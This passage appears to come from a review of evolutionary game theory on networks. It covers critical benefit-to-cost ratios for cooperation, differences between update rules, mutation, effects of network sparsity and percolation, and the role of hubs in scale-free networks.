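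The defector's lead on a complete graph, b + c(N − 1), gives the same number. If a player inflicts harm h instead of giving a benefit, b is −h. With 100 players, the lead becomes 99c − h, which is negative once h exceeds 99c. The spiteful player gains because it harms everyone except itself. The harm required grows with the population, so spite of this kind matters only in small groups. Allen and colleagues found that, of the 112 possible connected networks of six players, selection can favour cooperation on 43, spite on 65 and neither on four.

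Changing the model can stop a dense network from favouring spite. In *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems*, Zeng, Feng and Szolnoki (2025) let players interact with themselves and sometimes keep their own strategy when their place came up for replacement. If this tendency was strong enough, selection could favour cooperation even when everyone had more than N/2 partners.

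### The parallel with Hamilton's rule

W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection can favour helping a relative when b/c > 1/r, where r is the genetic relatedness between helper and recipient. Ohtsuki and colleagues noted the resemblance to their own rule for networks, b/c > k, in which 1/k takes the place of r. They wrote that the fewer friends a person has, the more strongly that person's fate is tied to theirs.

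The resemblance has a concrete cause. Offspring settle next to their parents, so neighbours often share a recent ancestor. Taylor and colleagues obtained their finite-population formula in just this way, by calculating the inclusive fitness effect of an act: its effects on the reproduction of everyone in the population, each weighted by that individual's relatedness to the actor. When one player helps another, the recipient becomes more likely to fill a vacancy, and somebody else therefore becomes less likely to. If the loser is also a relative of the helper, part of the gain is cancelled. For a regular graph the total is proportional to

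b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2),

and setting it to zero gives the critical ratio.

The threshold is k rather than k − 1 because relatives compete with each other. In the pair approximation, assortment (p − q) is 1/(k − 1). Substituting this for r in Hamilton's rule gives b/c > k − 1, which is also the condition for the average cooperator to earn more than the average defector. When b/c is between k − 1 and k, cooperators earn more on average, but selection still opposes them because they compete with nearby players, who get more help from them than the average defector does.

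Inclusive fitness does not replace the other methods in every game. Allen and colleagues note that in the donation game, each player contributes separately to everyone's fitness, so the effects can be added up. In a general two-player game, the effect of one player's strategy depends on the strategies of others, so no such sum exists for a single individual.

### What the critical ratio leaves out

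Some Prisoner's Dilemmas do not have a benefit-to-cost ratio at all. Nowak and May's grid game is one of them, with the temptation T as its only variable payoff. Ohtsuki and colleagues also derived a condition for general two-strategy games, and for that game it becomes

T < (k + 1)²/(k² − k + 1).

The temptation can be as high as 1.92 with four neighbours, 1.42 with eight and 1.16 with 20. More partners make cooperation harder here too, but these limits apply to large populations under weak selection. They cannot be compared directly with the limits on Nowak and May's grid, where players always copied the best earner.

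The critical ratios that Allen and colleagues derived for weak selection remained accurate in their simulations on irregular networks of 100 players. Cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5% in these simulations, roughly the reduction that other researchers had measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast. Stronger selection can prevent either strategy from taking over. Wang, Li and Szolnoki simulated 10,000 players on a grid, with death-birth updating and Nowak and May's payoffs at T = 1.7. Under weak selection the strategies drifted almost at random until one took over. When payoffs mattered ten times as much, cooperators and defectors settled into a lasting, shifting mixture. The chance of taking over is then a poor guide to how many players cooperate at a given time.

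The critical benefit-to-cost ratio also depends on the update rule, and under some rules selection never favours cooperators. In small populations, it also depends on where the cooperators start. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*, derived the critical ratio for any starting arrangement. With 12 players who have three partners each, a single cooperator needs a ratio of 5. Two adjacent cooperators with no partner in common need only 4.67, while two cooperators at least three links apart need 5.4. On some networks, selection cannot favour a lone cooperator at any ratio but can favour certain groups of cooperators. On others, adding a cooperator in the wrong place stops selection from favouring them. These differences shrink as the population grows, and for a fixed number of partners k, the critical ratio approaches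 k from every starting arrangement.

Even where selection favours cooperation, it may not do much for it. For regular graphs, with payoffs averaged over a player's partners, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is

ρ ≈ (1/N) × [1 + w(b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2))/2].

In a population of 100 players with four partners each, a single cooperator has about a 1.009% chance of taking over when the benefit of cooperation is b = 5, the cost is c = 1 and the strength of selection is w = 0.001. The chance is 1% for a neutral newcomer and 0.95% for a cooperator on the complete graph, where every player is connected to every other.

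The critical ratio is the benefit-to-cost ratio at which a lone cooperator's chance of taking over the population passes 1/N. It does not measure how fast that chance rises beyond this point, so comparing networks by their critical ratios can be misleading. McAvoy and Allen (2019) showed this in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* by constructing two irregular networks of 50 players. The first had the lower critical ratio, which would usually mean it was better for cooperation. But at b = 10 and c = 1, where selection favoured cooperation on both networks, selection raised a lone cooperator's chance more on the second.

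Under weak selection, the gain in a cooperator's chances is linear in b. Suppose that with c = 1, the line for one network crosses zero at b = 6 with a slope of one, and the line for another crosses at b = 7 with a slope of two. At b = 10 the gains are 4 and 6, so the network with the higher critical ratio has the larger gain. This reversal cannot happen between two regular graphs of the same size. In the formula above, a smaller k makes the line steeper without changing its value at b = 0, so fewer partners are better for cooperators at every positive benefit. Ranking networks by critical ratio can mislead when players have unequal numbers of links, as they do in most real networks.

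## Does the answer depend on how players change strategy?

The rule b/c > k assumes death-birth updating, and other update rules give different results on the same network. Under two common ones, selection never favours cooperators in the donation game on a regular graph, no matter how few partners each player has.

The table compares four rules on large regular graphs under weak selection. Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the conditions for the first three. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) showed in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* that pairwise comparison behaves like birth-death updating.

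| Update rule | What happens at each step | Selection favours cooperation if | With four partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | A random player dies, and its neighbours compete for the place in proportion to their fitness | b/c > k | b/c > 4 |
| Imitation | A random player keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with chances in proportion to fitness | b/c > k + 2 | b/c > 6 |
| Birth-death | A player reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | never | never |
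| Pairwise comparison | A random player looks at one random neighbour, and the more that neighbour earns by comparison, the likelier the player is to copy it | never | never |

### Why birth-death updating never favours cooperators

Under birth-death updating, a cooperator spreads by replacing a neighbouring defector, and it disappears when a neighbouring defector replaces it. The contest is therefore between two players who are linked to each other. Besides each other, both have k − 1 neighbours. With p and q again standing for the share of cooperators among the neighbours of cooperators and of defectors,

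cooperator's payoff = b(k − 1)p − ck,

defector's payoff = b(k − 1)q + b.

The last b is the help that the defector gets from the cooperator it competes with. As under death-birth updating, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, which is also worth b. The two benefits cancel, so the cooperator trails the defector by ck. With four partners and c = 1, the cooperator is 4 behind whether its help is worth 5 or 500 to each partner. With fewer partners the deficit is smaller, but even on a ring, where each player has two partners, it is 2.

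Meeting times give the exact result for a finite regular graph. The cooperator's competitor is now one step away instead of two, so selection favours cooperation if

−cT + b(T − t₁) > −c(T − t₁) + b(T − t₂).

Since t₁ = N − 1 and t₂ = N − 2, this simplifies to −b > c(N − 1), which no positive benefit can satisfy. The same condition holds on a complete graph, so under birth-death updating, a ring of 100 players is no better for cooperators than a population in which everyone plays everyone.

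Imitation falls between death-birth and birth-death updating because the player who reconsiders may keep its own strategy. Some contests are between two of its neighbours, as under death-birth updating, and the cooperator's lead in those is b − ck. Others are between the player and one of its neighbours, as under birth-death updating, and there the lead is −ck. The pair approximation gives k contests of the first type for every two of the second. With four partners, the total over six contests is 4(b − 4c) + 2(−4c), or 4b − 24c, which is positive if b/c > 6, compared with b/c > 4 under death-birth updating. This increase of two matters most on sparse networks, since it doubles the required ratio on a ring, from 2 to 4, but raises it by only a tenth when everyone has 20 partners.

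Ohtsuki and Nowak also showed that on a large regular graph the share of cooperators, x, still follows a replicator equation, but with altered payoffs. For the donation game in a well-mixed population, the equation is dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x). On the graph, the coefficient −c becomes b − ck under death-birth updating and −ck under birth-death updating, apart from a constant factor.

The rules give different results because they weight two effects differently. When two cooperators meet, each earns b − c more than a defector who meets another defector, which helps cooperators when players meet their own kind. But a cooperator who meets a defector earns b + c less than the defector, which hurts the cooperator when the two compete for the same place. Death-birth updating weights the first effect k + 1 times as heavily as the second, and imitation weights it (k + 3)/3 times as heavily. Birth-death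 updating weights them equally, so they sum to (b − c) − (b + c) = −2c, which does not depend on the benefit b.

### Copying people one does not play with

All of these results assume that players copy the same people they play with. A person may instead deal with colleagues and take a friend or a celebrity as a model. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, gave each player h partners to play with and g neighbours who compete for its place when it dies, with l players belonging to both groups. Under death-birth updating, weak selection and a large population, selection favours cooperation if

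b/c > hg/l.

When the two networks are identical, h, g and l all equal k, so the condition is again b/c > k. If each player has four neighbours in each network but only two of them are the same in both, the critical ratio rises from 4 to 8. If the networks share no neighbours, selection never favours cooperation.

Neighbours resemble each other because they copy each other, so a partner with no copying link to a player is no more likely to cooperate than anyone else in the population. Cooperators therefore get extra help only through the l shared links. On average, a cooperator has l/g more cooperating partners than the defector it competes with. It gains b from each of them and loses c for each of the h partners it helps, so its average payoff advantage is bl/g − ch.

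The formula is symmetric in h and g, so having many role models is as harmful to cooperation as having many partners. If players have four partners but can copy 16 other players as well as those four, the critical ratio is 4 × 20/4 = 20. This fits simulations by Ifti and colleagues, in which widening the area for either playing or copying could destroy cooperation.

To test the formula, Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco generated 3,000 pairs of networks for each combination of h, g and l and ran 5,000 simulations on each pair. The critical ratio was somewhat higher than predicted in small populations. For players with eight partners to play with, six to copy and four in both groups, the formula gives a ratio of 12, but the deviation measured with 100 players implies about 15. With 500 players, the deviation was about a fifth as large.

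### Random exploration

So far, every new player has inherited or copied its strategy exactly. But mutation sometimes changes an inherited strategy, and people sometimes try something that nobody around them is doing. A defector that arises this way inside a cluster of cooperators can exploit all its neighbours, while a cooperator that arises among defectors gets no help.

Allen, Traulsen and colleagues (2012), in *How mutation affects evolutionary games on graphs*, calculated how much mutation harms cooperators. In their model, a new player takes its parent's strategy with probability 1 − u and a random one with probability u. With mutation, neither strategy can take over permanently, so they counted cooperation as favoured if cooperators made up more than half the population in the long run.

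The calculation needs the probability s that two neighbours inherited their strategies from a common ancestor without any mutation on the way. For death-birth updating on a large random regular graph, the condition is

b/c > k / [(k − 1)s].

Without mutation, s is 1/(k − 1) and the condition is b/c > k. Mutation lowers s and so raises the critical ratio. The square grid needs a longer formula. With four partners each, the two formulas give these critical ratios for large populations:

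| Chance of a random strategy (u) | Random network | Square grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1% | 4.08 | 4.26 |
| 5% | 4.40 | 4.91 |
| 10% | 4.82 | 5.59 |
| 20% | 5.74 | 6.92 |

Mutation reduces the resemblance between neighbours more on the grid than on a large random network. Two neighbours on the grid always have a common ancestor, but it may have lived very long ago, which leaves more time for a mutation to make them differ. On a large random network, their lines of descent, traced back in time, either meet soon or probably never meet.

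Simulations on a 20-by-20 grid and on random networks of 400 players with three partners each matched the formulas well. At any given mutation rate, fewer partners still make cooperation easier. Allen and colleagues proved that under birth-death updating, selection does not favour cooperation at any mutation rate, because helping a neighbour makes the neighbour's offspring more likely to displace the helper.

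The harm from mutation also depends on how many players already cooperate. In simulations from *How mutation alters fitness of cooperation in networked evolutionary games* (2017), mutation reduced cooperation at every starting level of cooperation. On networks where every player has the same number of neighbors, the reduction was greatest when most players cooperated. On scale-free networks it was greatest when few did, possibly because well-connected players surrounded by cooperators can withstand a few random defectors.

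### When payoffs matter more

Weak selection makes these calculations possible because the process differs only slightly from random drift. When payoffs strongly affect who gets copied, the whole arrangement of strategies matters. On a complete graph of 100 players, only the number of cooperators matters, so there are 101 possible states, but on a general network of the same size it also matters which players cooperate, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

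There is probably no fast general way to predict whether a new strategy can take over. *The computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics* (Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2016) covers general two-strategy games in which a player's chance of reproducing is proportional to its total payoff, or zero if that total is negative. It proves that deciding whether a newcomer's strategy has any chance of taking over is NP-hard, so a fast method would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has found one. Estimating the chance is harder still, at least as difficult as counting all the solutions to such problems.

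These proofs concern methods that must work for every network, and exact answers exist for a few special shapes, such as a star with one player in the middle. According to a 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, theory now gives exact conditions under weak selection for simple games that end with one strategy taking over. On irregular networks, even this requires solving equations for every pair of players. With about 1,000 players, the equations need more memory than a personal laptop has, and the largest population the reviewers found in the literature had about 5,000. The same laptop can easily simulate 160,000 players.

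Theorists can apply a condition derived for one update rule to a new game fairly easily, but a new update rule usually requires a new derivation. Wang and colleagues also note that the theory covers local statistics, such as how often neighbours share a strategy, but not patterns that develop over large distances and long times. Researchers rely on simulation to study those patterns.

### Noise and triangles

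The effect of triangles of mutual neighbours depends on how closely players follow payoffs. Chen proved that under weak selection, triangles do not change the rule b/c > k on large regular graphs. When players follow payoffs closely, triangles can determine whether cooperators survive, as Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki found in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*.

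They used pairwise comparison, with the chance of copying a neighbour set at

1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/K]),

where K is the noise. If a neighbour earns 0.5 more, a player copies it with a probability of 99% at K = 0.1 but only 60% at K = 1.2. Very high noise corresponds to weak selection. The payoffs were those of Nowak and May's grid, without self-play: two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T from a cooperator, and everything else is 0. The researchers looked for the highest temptation T at which some cooperators survive.

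On a square grid, which has no triangles, this limit was highest at K of about 0.32. It fell towards 1 as the noise rose, as the weak-selection result would suggest, but also as the noise approached zero, so a moderate tendency to make mistakes helped cooperators. Pairwise comparison can therefore sustain some cooperation once selection is no longer weak, at least in this game, where cooperators lose nothing by meeting a defector.

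The kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that touch at their corners, also gives everyone four neighbours, but cooperators did best there without noise. They survived up to T = 1.5, and every increase in noise lowered that limit. In a third network, players formed blocks of four mutual neighbours, and each player had one link to another block. This network has even more triangles than the kagome lattice, yet it gave almost the same results as the square grid. Its triangles are confined to their blocks, whereas those in the kagome lattice join up across the whole network. Each block is also a small complete graph, which favours defectors.

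In *Cooperation in noisy case*, Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki explain how triangles help cooperators when noise is low. Suppose the three players of one triangle cooperate and everyone else defects. Each cooperator earns 2, and each defector next to it earns T, which is less than 2. One of these defectors copies its cooperating neighbour. It now earns only 1 and would soon switch back, but the remaining defector in its triangle has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2T, while the original cooperator has three and earns 3. If T < 1.5, the remaining defector is likely to copy the original cooperator too, which completes a second triangle of cooperators. The process can then repeat from triangle to triangle.

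Cooperation stops spreading where two growing branches of cooperators meet, because a defector between them can exploit cooperators on both sides. Branches often meet on a flat lattice but do so less often on a random network of triangles, where cooperators did better at low noise than on any other network with four partners that Vukov and colleagues compared. When the noise level, K, was above about 0.4, the best network was a random one with almost no triangles or other short loops. The order of the networks therefore depends on how closely players follow payoffs, even when everyone has four partners.

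These simulations also show that the pair approximation can be far off outside weak selection. On a square grid with almost no noise, it predicts that cooperators survive up to T = 2, but in the simulations they die out at any T above 1. Szabó and colleagues got the right pattern only when they tracked blocks of four or nine players instead of pairs.

### Changing strategy together

Under all the rules above, players copy others. If they instead choose the strategy with the highest payoff for themselves, sparse links alone don't help cooperators, because defecting raises a player's payoff by c per partner on every network. Angus and Newton (2020) started from this case in *Collaboration leads to cooperation on sparse networks* and let small groups choose their strategies together.

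One study simulated 32 players on random networks. In each period, a single player or a connected group of two to five players reconsidered whether to cooperate. A group switched together to cooperation or defection only if no member would lose by it. In the main version, a cooperator gave up 1 so that a partner gained 3. Players acting alone always chose to defect.

A group of defectors benefits from switching to cooperation together if enough of each member's partners are in the group. A member with d partners, m of them in the group, gains bm and loses cd, so it agrees to switch if m/d is at least c/b, which is one third here. Partners outside the group increase the loss without increasing the gain. Three defectors who are all partners of one another can all agree if none of them has more than six partners. A group has at most five members, so each member has at most four partners inside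 it, and a defector with more than 12 partners never gains from such a switch.

Cooperation was zero at every network density when players made no joint decisions. It rose as groups made more of the decisions, and it rose faster on sparse networks, exceeding 70% in some versions. At a fixed frequency of joint decisions, cooperation declined as density increased. In a dense example, only three of the 32 players cooperated to any real extent, between 10% and 30% of the time. The results were similar for other population sizes and when only groups of mutual neighbours could act together.

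This kind of cooperation is not stable. Each member of a cooperating group would still earn more by defecting, and defects the next time it decides alone, so the share of cooperators rises and falls. When Angus and Newton suspended joint decisions for 1,000 periods, cooperation quickly fell to zero, and it recovered just as quickly when joint decisions resumed.

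## Can a network be too sparse?

On large regular graphs with death-birth updating, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is about k, the number of partners each player has. Cooperators therefore do best on the ring, the sparsest connected network in which everyone has the same number of partners. But in simulations on other networks, cooperation often peaks at an intermediate number of links and declines when players have fewer.

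### Why very sparse networks can fail

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of average degree on cooperation in networked evolutionary game*, simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma on random, scale-free and small-world networks. In small-world networks, most links are local and a few lead far away. On all three types, the share of cooperators peaked at particular average degrees. Peng and Li (2020), in *Organization of cooperation in fractal structures*, found that the best average degree on random networks was fairly high and depended on the temptation to defect. No cooperators survived at an average degree of 1, which they attribute to the lack of compact groups in such a sparse network.

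The payoffs in Peng and Li's simulations, which match those in Nowak and May's grid game, help show why compact groups matter. When the temptation T is slightly above 1, a cooperator with only one cooperating partner earns 1, less than any neighboring defector. With two cooperating partners it earns 2, more than a defector that exploits only that cooperator. In a 2-by-2 block on a square grid, every member has two cooperating partners. But if the links within a group form no closed loops, the members at its ends have only one partner in the group. A random network with an average degree of 1 has hardly any loops, and 37% of its players have no partners.

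The effect of extra links also depends on how players calculate their payoffs. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014), a study of populations that start with few cooperators, found that as the average degree rises, cooperation declines if players add up their earnings from all partners but increases if they average them.

*Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) reports no peak on random networks. In a public goods game, each member of a group can pay into a pot, which grows by some factor and is then shared equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. The factor at which selection begins to favour cooperators rises with the average degree, so sparser networks are better by this measure. This does not contradict Tang and colleagues, who instead measured how many cooperators remained.

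### Emptying part of a grid

*If players are sparse social dilemmas are too* (2012) examines the peak in most detail. Wang and colleagues emptied a random share of the sites on four grids before the game began: honeycomb, with three neighbours per site, square, with four, and triangular and cubic, with six. The grids had 200 to 1,200 sites per side. Half the players started as cooperators, and the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs were again those of Nowak and May.

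At each step, a random player tried to pass its strategy to a random neighbour. On the square grid, a player that earned 1 more than the neighbour succeeded 92% of the time, and one that earned 1 less succeeded 8% of the time. When players instead always copied their best-earning neighbour, the grid often froze with fewer cooperators than it could support, and the outcome depended on the starting positions. With some randomness in copying, the starting positions no longer mattered once players occupied more than a fifth of the sites, and cooperation had a clear peak.

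The share of cooperators changes in stages as the grid fills:

1. On an almost empty grid, it stays at its starting value of 50%, because most players have no neighbour to copy. If players occupy 10% of the sites on a square grid, about 66% of them have no neighbours.
2. As small groups form, defectors exploit the cooperators in them, and there are too few connections for cooperators to build protective clusters. The share falls in the same way at every level of temptation.
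3. At higher densities, temptation makes a difference. If it is high, the share keeps falling. If it is moderate, cooperators form compact clusters, while the remaining gaps limit how many of them a defector can reach, and the share rises to a peak.
4. As the last gaps fill, defectors reach more cooperators and the share falls again, unless the temptation is very low.

Cooperation peaked at an intermediate density on all four grids. When the temptation to defect was close to the level at which cooperators would die out on a full grid, the peak was near the percolation threshold. Below that threshold, the players are split into separate clusters, so a successful group of cooperators cannot spread beyond its own cluster. Just above it, a connected path runs across the whole grid, but each player still has few neighbours.

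Wang and colleagues repeated the simulations with two other games. In the snowdrift game, cooperating is the better reply to a defector (T > R > S > P), and cooperation again peaked at an intermediate density. In the stag hunt, cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator (R > T > P > S), so a player's only reason to defect is the risk that the partner will. In this game, the whole population cooperated once the density passed the threshold, and the share of cooperators did not fall as the grid filled.

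### When players stop copying

The peak disappeared under what Wang and colleagues call myopic updating, in which players do not copy others but usually choose whichever strategy would earn them more against their current neighbours.

In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns T − 1 more than cooperating for each cooperating neighbour and nothing more for each defecting one. A player with no cooperating neighbours therefore chooses at random, and each cooperating neighbour adds to the incentive to defect. The share of cooperators fell steadily as the grid filled. In the snowdrift game, cooperators and defectors tended to alternate in a chessboard pattern, which raised the share only slightly. In the stag hunt, the population moved towards whichever strategy the payoffs favoured, and the percolation threshold had no effect.

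Wang and colleagues concluded that the peak depends on cooperation spreading from neighbour to neighbour. But myopic players would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma on any network, connected or not, so the test shows that the peak requires copying but is weaker evidence that connectedness causes it.

Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) provide a better test in a companion paper, *Percolation threshold determines the optimal population density for public cooperation*. They simulated a public goods game in which each player belonged to up to five overlapping groups, then let players pass strategies to anyone in these groups instead of only to their nearest neighbours. This let strategies jump over gaps, so the population became connected at a lower density. Cooperation also peaked at a lower density, as expected if connectedness is the cause.

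The companion paper also shows that vacancies help cooperators only up to a point. On a full square grid, cooperators died out if the pot was multiplied by less than 3.75, and took over completely if it was multiplied by more than 5.5. Emptying some sites lowered both thresholds. But when players occupied less than about 60% of the sites, cooperators could not take over completely even if the multiplier was very large.

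### The wrong thresholds

Wang and colleagues compared their peaks in the three two-player games with the percolation thresholds 0.5, 0.6527, 0.3472 and 0.2488. These are the thresholds for removing links at random while keeping every site. The simulations removed players instead, and the thresholds for that are higher:

| Grid | Neighbours per site | Threshold quoted (removing links) | Threshold for removing players |
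|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 3 | 0.653 | 0.697 |
| Square | 4 | 0.500 | 0.593 |
| Triangular | 6 | 0.347 | 0.500 |
| Cubic | 6 | 0.249 | 0.312 |

They noticed that the best density was "a bit higher" than the threshold. They explained that some players defect, so the population has to be denser than the threshold before the cooperators alone can form a connected path. But much of the gap may exist because they used the wrong thresholds. The companion paper uses the right ones, and its gaps are small: the best density is about 0.62 on the square grid, against a threshold of 0.59, and about 0.55 on the triangular grid, against 0.5. Using the wrong thresholds does not undermine the main finding, because both sets put the four grids in the same order.

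### Removing links instead of players

Peng and Li removed links from a square grid of 10,000 players but kept every player in place. Cooperation was highest when half the links, or slightly more, remained. Half is the percolation threshold for removing links, and it leaves players with two neighbours on average. In the public goods game, cooperation is highest when 62% of sites are occupied, which gives players about 2.5 neighbours on average.

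Near the threshold, the grid consists of compact groups joined by a few thin connections. Peng and Li explain the peak with an example in which a single go-between with only two links connects a group of cooperators to a group of defectors. The temptation is 1.05, and the cooperator next to the go-between earns 3 from its own group.

- If the go-between defects, it earns 1.05 from that cooperator. The chance that it passes defection on to the cooperator, who earns 3, is about three in a billion per attempt.
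- If the go-between cooperates, it earns 1 and the defector on its other side earns 1.05. The difference is so small that the go-between has a 38% chance of converting the defector.

Cooperation can therefore spread across the connection, but defection almost never does. This can be slow, because the go-between often switches back to defecting. On another network of compact groups with thin connections, the share of cooperators rose in sudden steps as whole groups of defectors switched to cooperating, and some runs did not settle within the available computing time.

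This advantage depends on players sometimes copying a neighbour who earns slightly less. When Peng and Li ruled that out, the peak disappeared and cooperation declined steadily as more links remained. The advantage also depends on low temptation. Raising T from 1.05 to 1.5 reduces the cooperating go-between's chance of converting the defector from 38% to 0.7%.

Under either rule, removing some links from the full grid increased cooperation. Below the threshold, however, the grid breaks into pieces, and the outcome depends almost entirely on where cooperators and defectors started.

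### Passing help on

Intermediate peaks also occur on regular graphs, where nobody is isolated. *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026) studies upstream reciprocators, who help someone because somebody else has helped them. They help if the last player who could have helped them did so, and refuse otherwise. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raises the partner's by 1.

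The simulations placed reciprocators and defectors on random regular networks. In each generation, every linked pair met once on average, with one of the two able to help the other. Successful strategies then spread to neighbours. In further runs, Dubey and Chakraborty added players who help anyone with a good reputation. The table gives the degree at which upstream reciprocators were most common among 150 players:

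| Between generations | Reciprocators and defectors only | With reputation-based helpers |
|---|---|---|
| All players are replaced, and all start out willing to help | 3 | 4 |
| About a tenth update their strategy, and all start out willing to help | 2 | about 5 |
| About a tenth update their strategy, and only new players start out willing to help | 3 | 3 |

On a ring, a row of reciprocators has a defector at each end. If the whole population updates at once, such rows rarely last, and a degree of 3 allows larger groups to form. If only a tenth of the players update at a time, a row can last for many generations, and having only two exposed ends becomes an advantage. Beyond the best degree, additional links mainly give defectors more ways into the groups.

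Dubey and Chakraborty checked this explanation by dividing the average size of the reciprocators' groups by the number of links between reciprocators and defectors. Without reputation-based helpers, this ratio was highest at the degree where reciprocators were most common under all three schemes. The ratio and the frequency of reciprocators come from the same simulations, so the match describes the outcome more than it predicts it. With reputation-based helpers, a similar measure peaked at a degree of 9 under the second scheme, although reciprocators were most common at about 5.

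The peak at a degree of 3 is a modest exception to the rule that fewer partners are better, since only the ring is sparser. Even at this peak, defectors usually predominated. Without reputation-based helpers, reciprocators outnumbered defectors only under the third scheme, and only at a degree of 3. Many reciprocators also survived on denser networks under that scheme, but they had met so many defectors that they had stopped helping, and almost nobody cooperated.

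### When does a network act as if it were complete?

A network's structure can stop having an effect long before everyone is linked to everyone. Erovenko and Broom (2023), in *The evolution of cooperation in a mobile population on random networks*, simulated 50 players, each with a home site on a network. Ten times per generation, the players could stay put or move to a neighbouring site, and they played a public goods game with whoever they met. Moving lowered a player's payoff by an amount that varied between runs. Players tended to stay with cooperators and leave defectors.

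For each moving cost, Erovenko and Broom determined whether selection favoured newcomers who cooperate, newcomers who defect, both or neither. They compared the results with those on a complete graph, where every site has 49 neighbours. From a certain average degree upwards, the results were the same:

| Network | Average degree at which results match the complete graph | Network density |
|---|---|---|
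| Random regular | 6 | 0.12 |
| Random | 9.8 | 0.20 |
| Scale-free | 10.6 | 0.22 |
| Small-world | 12 | 0.24 |

At these degrees, two sites were only about two links apart on average. In a second version, where players' willingness to help changed as often as their tendency to move, the match usually required more links, with a degree of 10 on random regular networks and 18 on small-world networks.

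Cooperators do better in this model when the network behaves like a complete graph, because having many sites within reach makes it easier to escape defectors and regroup elsewhere. In the first version of the model, selection never favoured defectors on the complete graph, but it did on a ring when the penalty for moving was high. The results therefore show how many links it takes to erase the effect of a network's shape, not that cooperation collapses at that point.

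Players who stay in place can also approach the well-mixed result with few links. *Social dilemmas, network reciprocity and the small-world property* (2024) compares 4 and 16 neighbours in populations of 10,000. With snowdrift payoffs, full cooperation became rarer with 16 neighbours, a density of 0.0016, and the outcome moved towards the mixture of strategies expected in a well-mixed population. The density at which a network starts to act as complete differs between models. The collapse in Ifti and colleagues' investment game came at a density of 0.024, whereas under weak selection and death-birth updating the critical ratio becomes infinite only at a density of about one half.

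### Survival and total gains

A sparse network can help cooperators survive but limit how much they earn. In a donation game where everyone cooperates, a player with k partners earns k(b − c), where b is the benefit and c the cost of each donation. With b = 5 and c = 1, each player earns 16 with four partners and 40 with ten. But on a large network with death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation with four partners and defection with ten, and players earn nothing if everyone defects.

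The ring has the lowest critical ratio, but its players earn only 8 each. If the aim is to maximize total gains, the best network is the densest one on which cooperation still survives. The results of Ifti and colleagues fit this pattern, with total gains highest just before the collapse. If everyone makes the average investment, earnings per game multiplied by the number of partners come to 36 per player with 8 partners, 108 with 24, 192 with 48 and 256 with 80, then fall back to 36 with 120.

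This trade-off exists because each extra partner brings extra help. If a cooperator instead divides a fixed amount of help among its partners, everyone in a cooperative population earns b − c, whatever the degree.

Vacant sites also limit how much players can earn. If everyone cooperates under Nowak and May's payoffs, each player earns 4 on a full square grid, but the average is only about 2.5 when 62% of the sites are occupied. Emptying sites can therefore raise average earnings only when the temptation to defect is high enough to greatly reduce cooperation on the full grid. On an almost empty grid, half the players are still cooperators, but hardly any have a neighbour to help.

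## Does the number of links matter, or how they are arranged?

On regular graphs, under weak selection and death-birth updating, the critical ratio depends only on the number of players and the degree, not on how the links are arranged. When players have unequal numbers of partners, however, adding links can make cooperation easier.

In a star, one central player, the hub, has a link to every other player, and these leaves have no links to one another. Suppose players average their payoffs over their partners. When the hub dies, the leaves compete for its place, and all of them received the same help from the same hub. A cooperating leaf differs from a defecting one only in paying c, so no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. Allen and colleagues calculated the critical ratio for several networks built from stars with many leaves:

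| Network | Average degree | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 2 | no ratio suffices |
| One star, with leaves linked in pairs | 3 | 8 |
| One star, with leaves linked in a ring | 4 | 7.7 |
| Two stars, with a link between the hubs | 2 | 2.5 |
| Many stars, with every hub linked to every other | 2 | 1.5 |

Links between leaves favour cooperation because a cooperating leaf can then receive help that its competitors do not get. Links between hubs favour it more. If a hub surrounded by defectors dies, a neighbouring hub whose leaves all cooperate earns almost b − c per partner and competes with leaves that earn nothing. If a hub surrounded by cooperators dies, a neighbouring defecting hub earns almost nothing and competes with leaves that earn b − c. Contests between two stars therefore favour the one with cooperators.

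The last network has a critical ratio below its average degree. None of the 1.3 million random networks that Allen and colleagues examined had this property, so it takes a special design.

### Hubs that protect themselves

Interest in hubs grew after Santos and Pacheco simulated games on scale-free networks in 2005. They built the networks by adding players one at a time, with newcomers more likely to link to players who already had many partners. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* reports that cooperators became dominant in their simulations over the whole range of payoffs for both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game.

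For example, suppose two linked hubs have 50 partners each, half of whom cooperate, and one hub cooperates while the other defects. If players add up their earnings under the payoffs of Nowak and May's grid game with T = 1.5, the cooperating hub earns 25 and the defecting hub 37.5. Both earn far more than players with few partners, so each hub's partners tend to copy it.

Copying raises the cooperating hub's earnings and lowers the defecting hub's. Once all its partners except the defecting hub have copied it, the cooperating hub earns 49. The defecting hub's other partners have copied it and now defect, so it earns only 1.5, all from the cooperating hub. In a common version of the copying rule, a player who compares itself with a higher-earning partner copies it with a probability equal to the difference in earnings divided by T times the larger of the two degrees. The defecting hub then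 has a 63% chance of copying the cooperating hub, and its partners will tend to follow.

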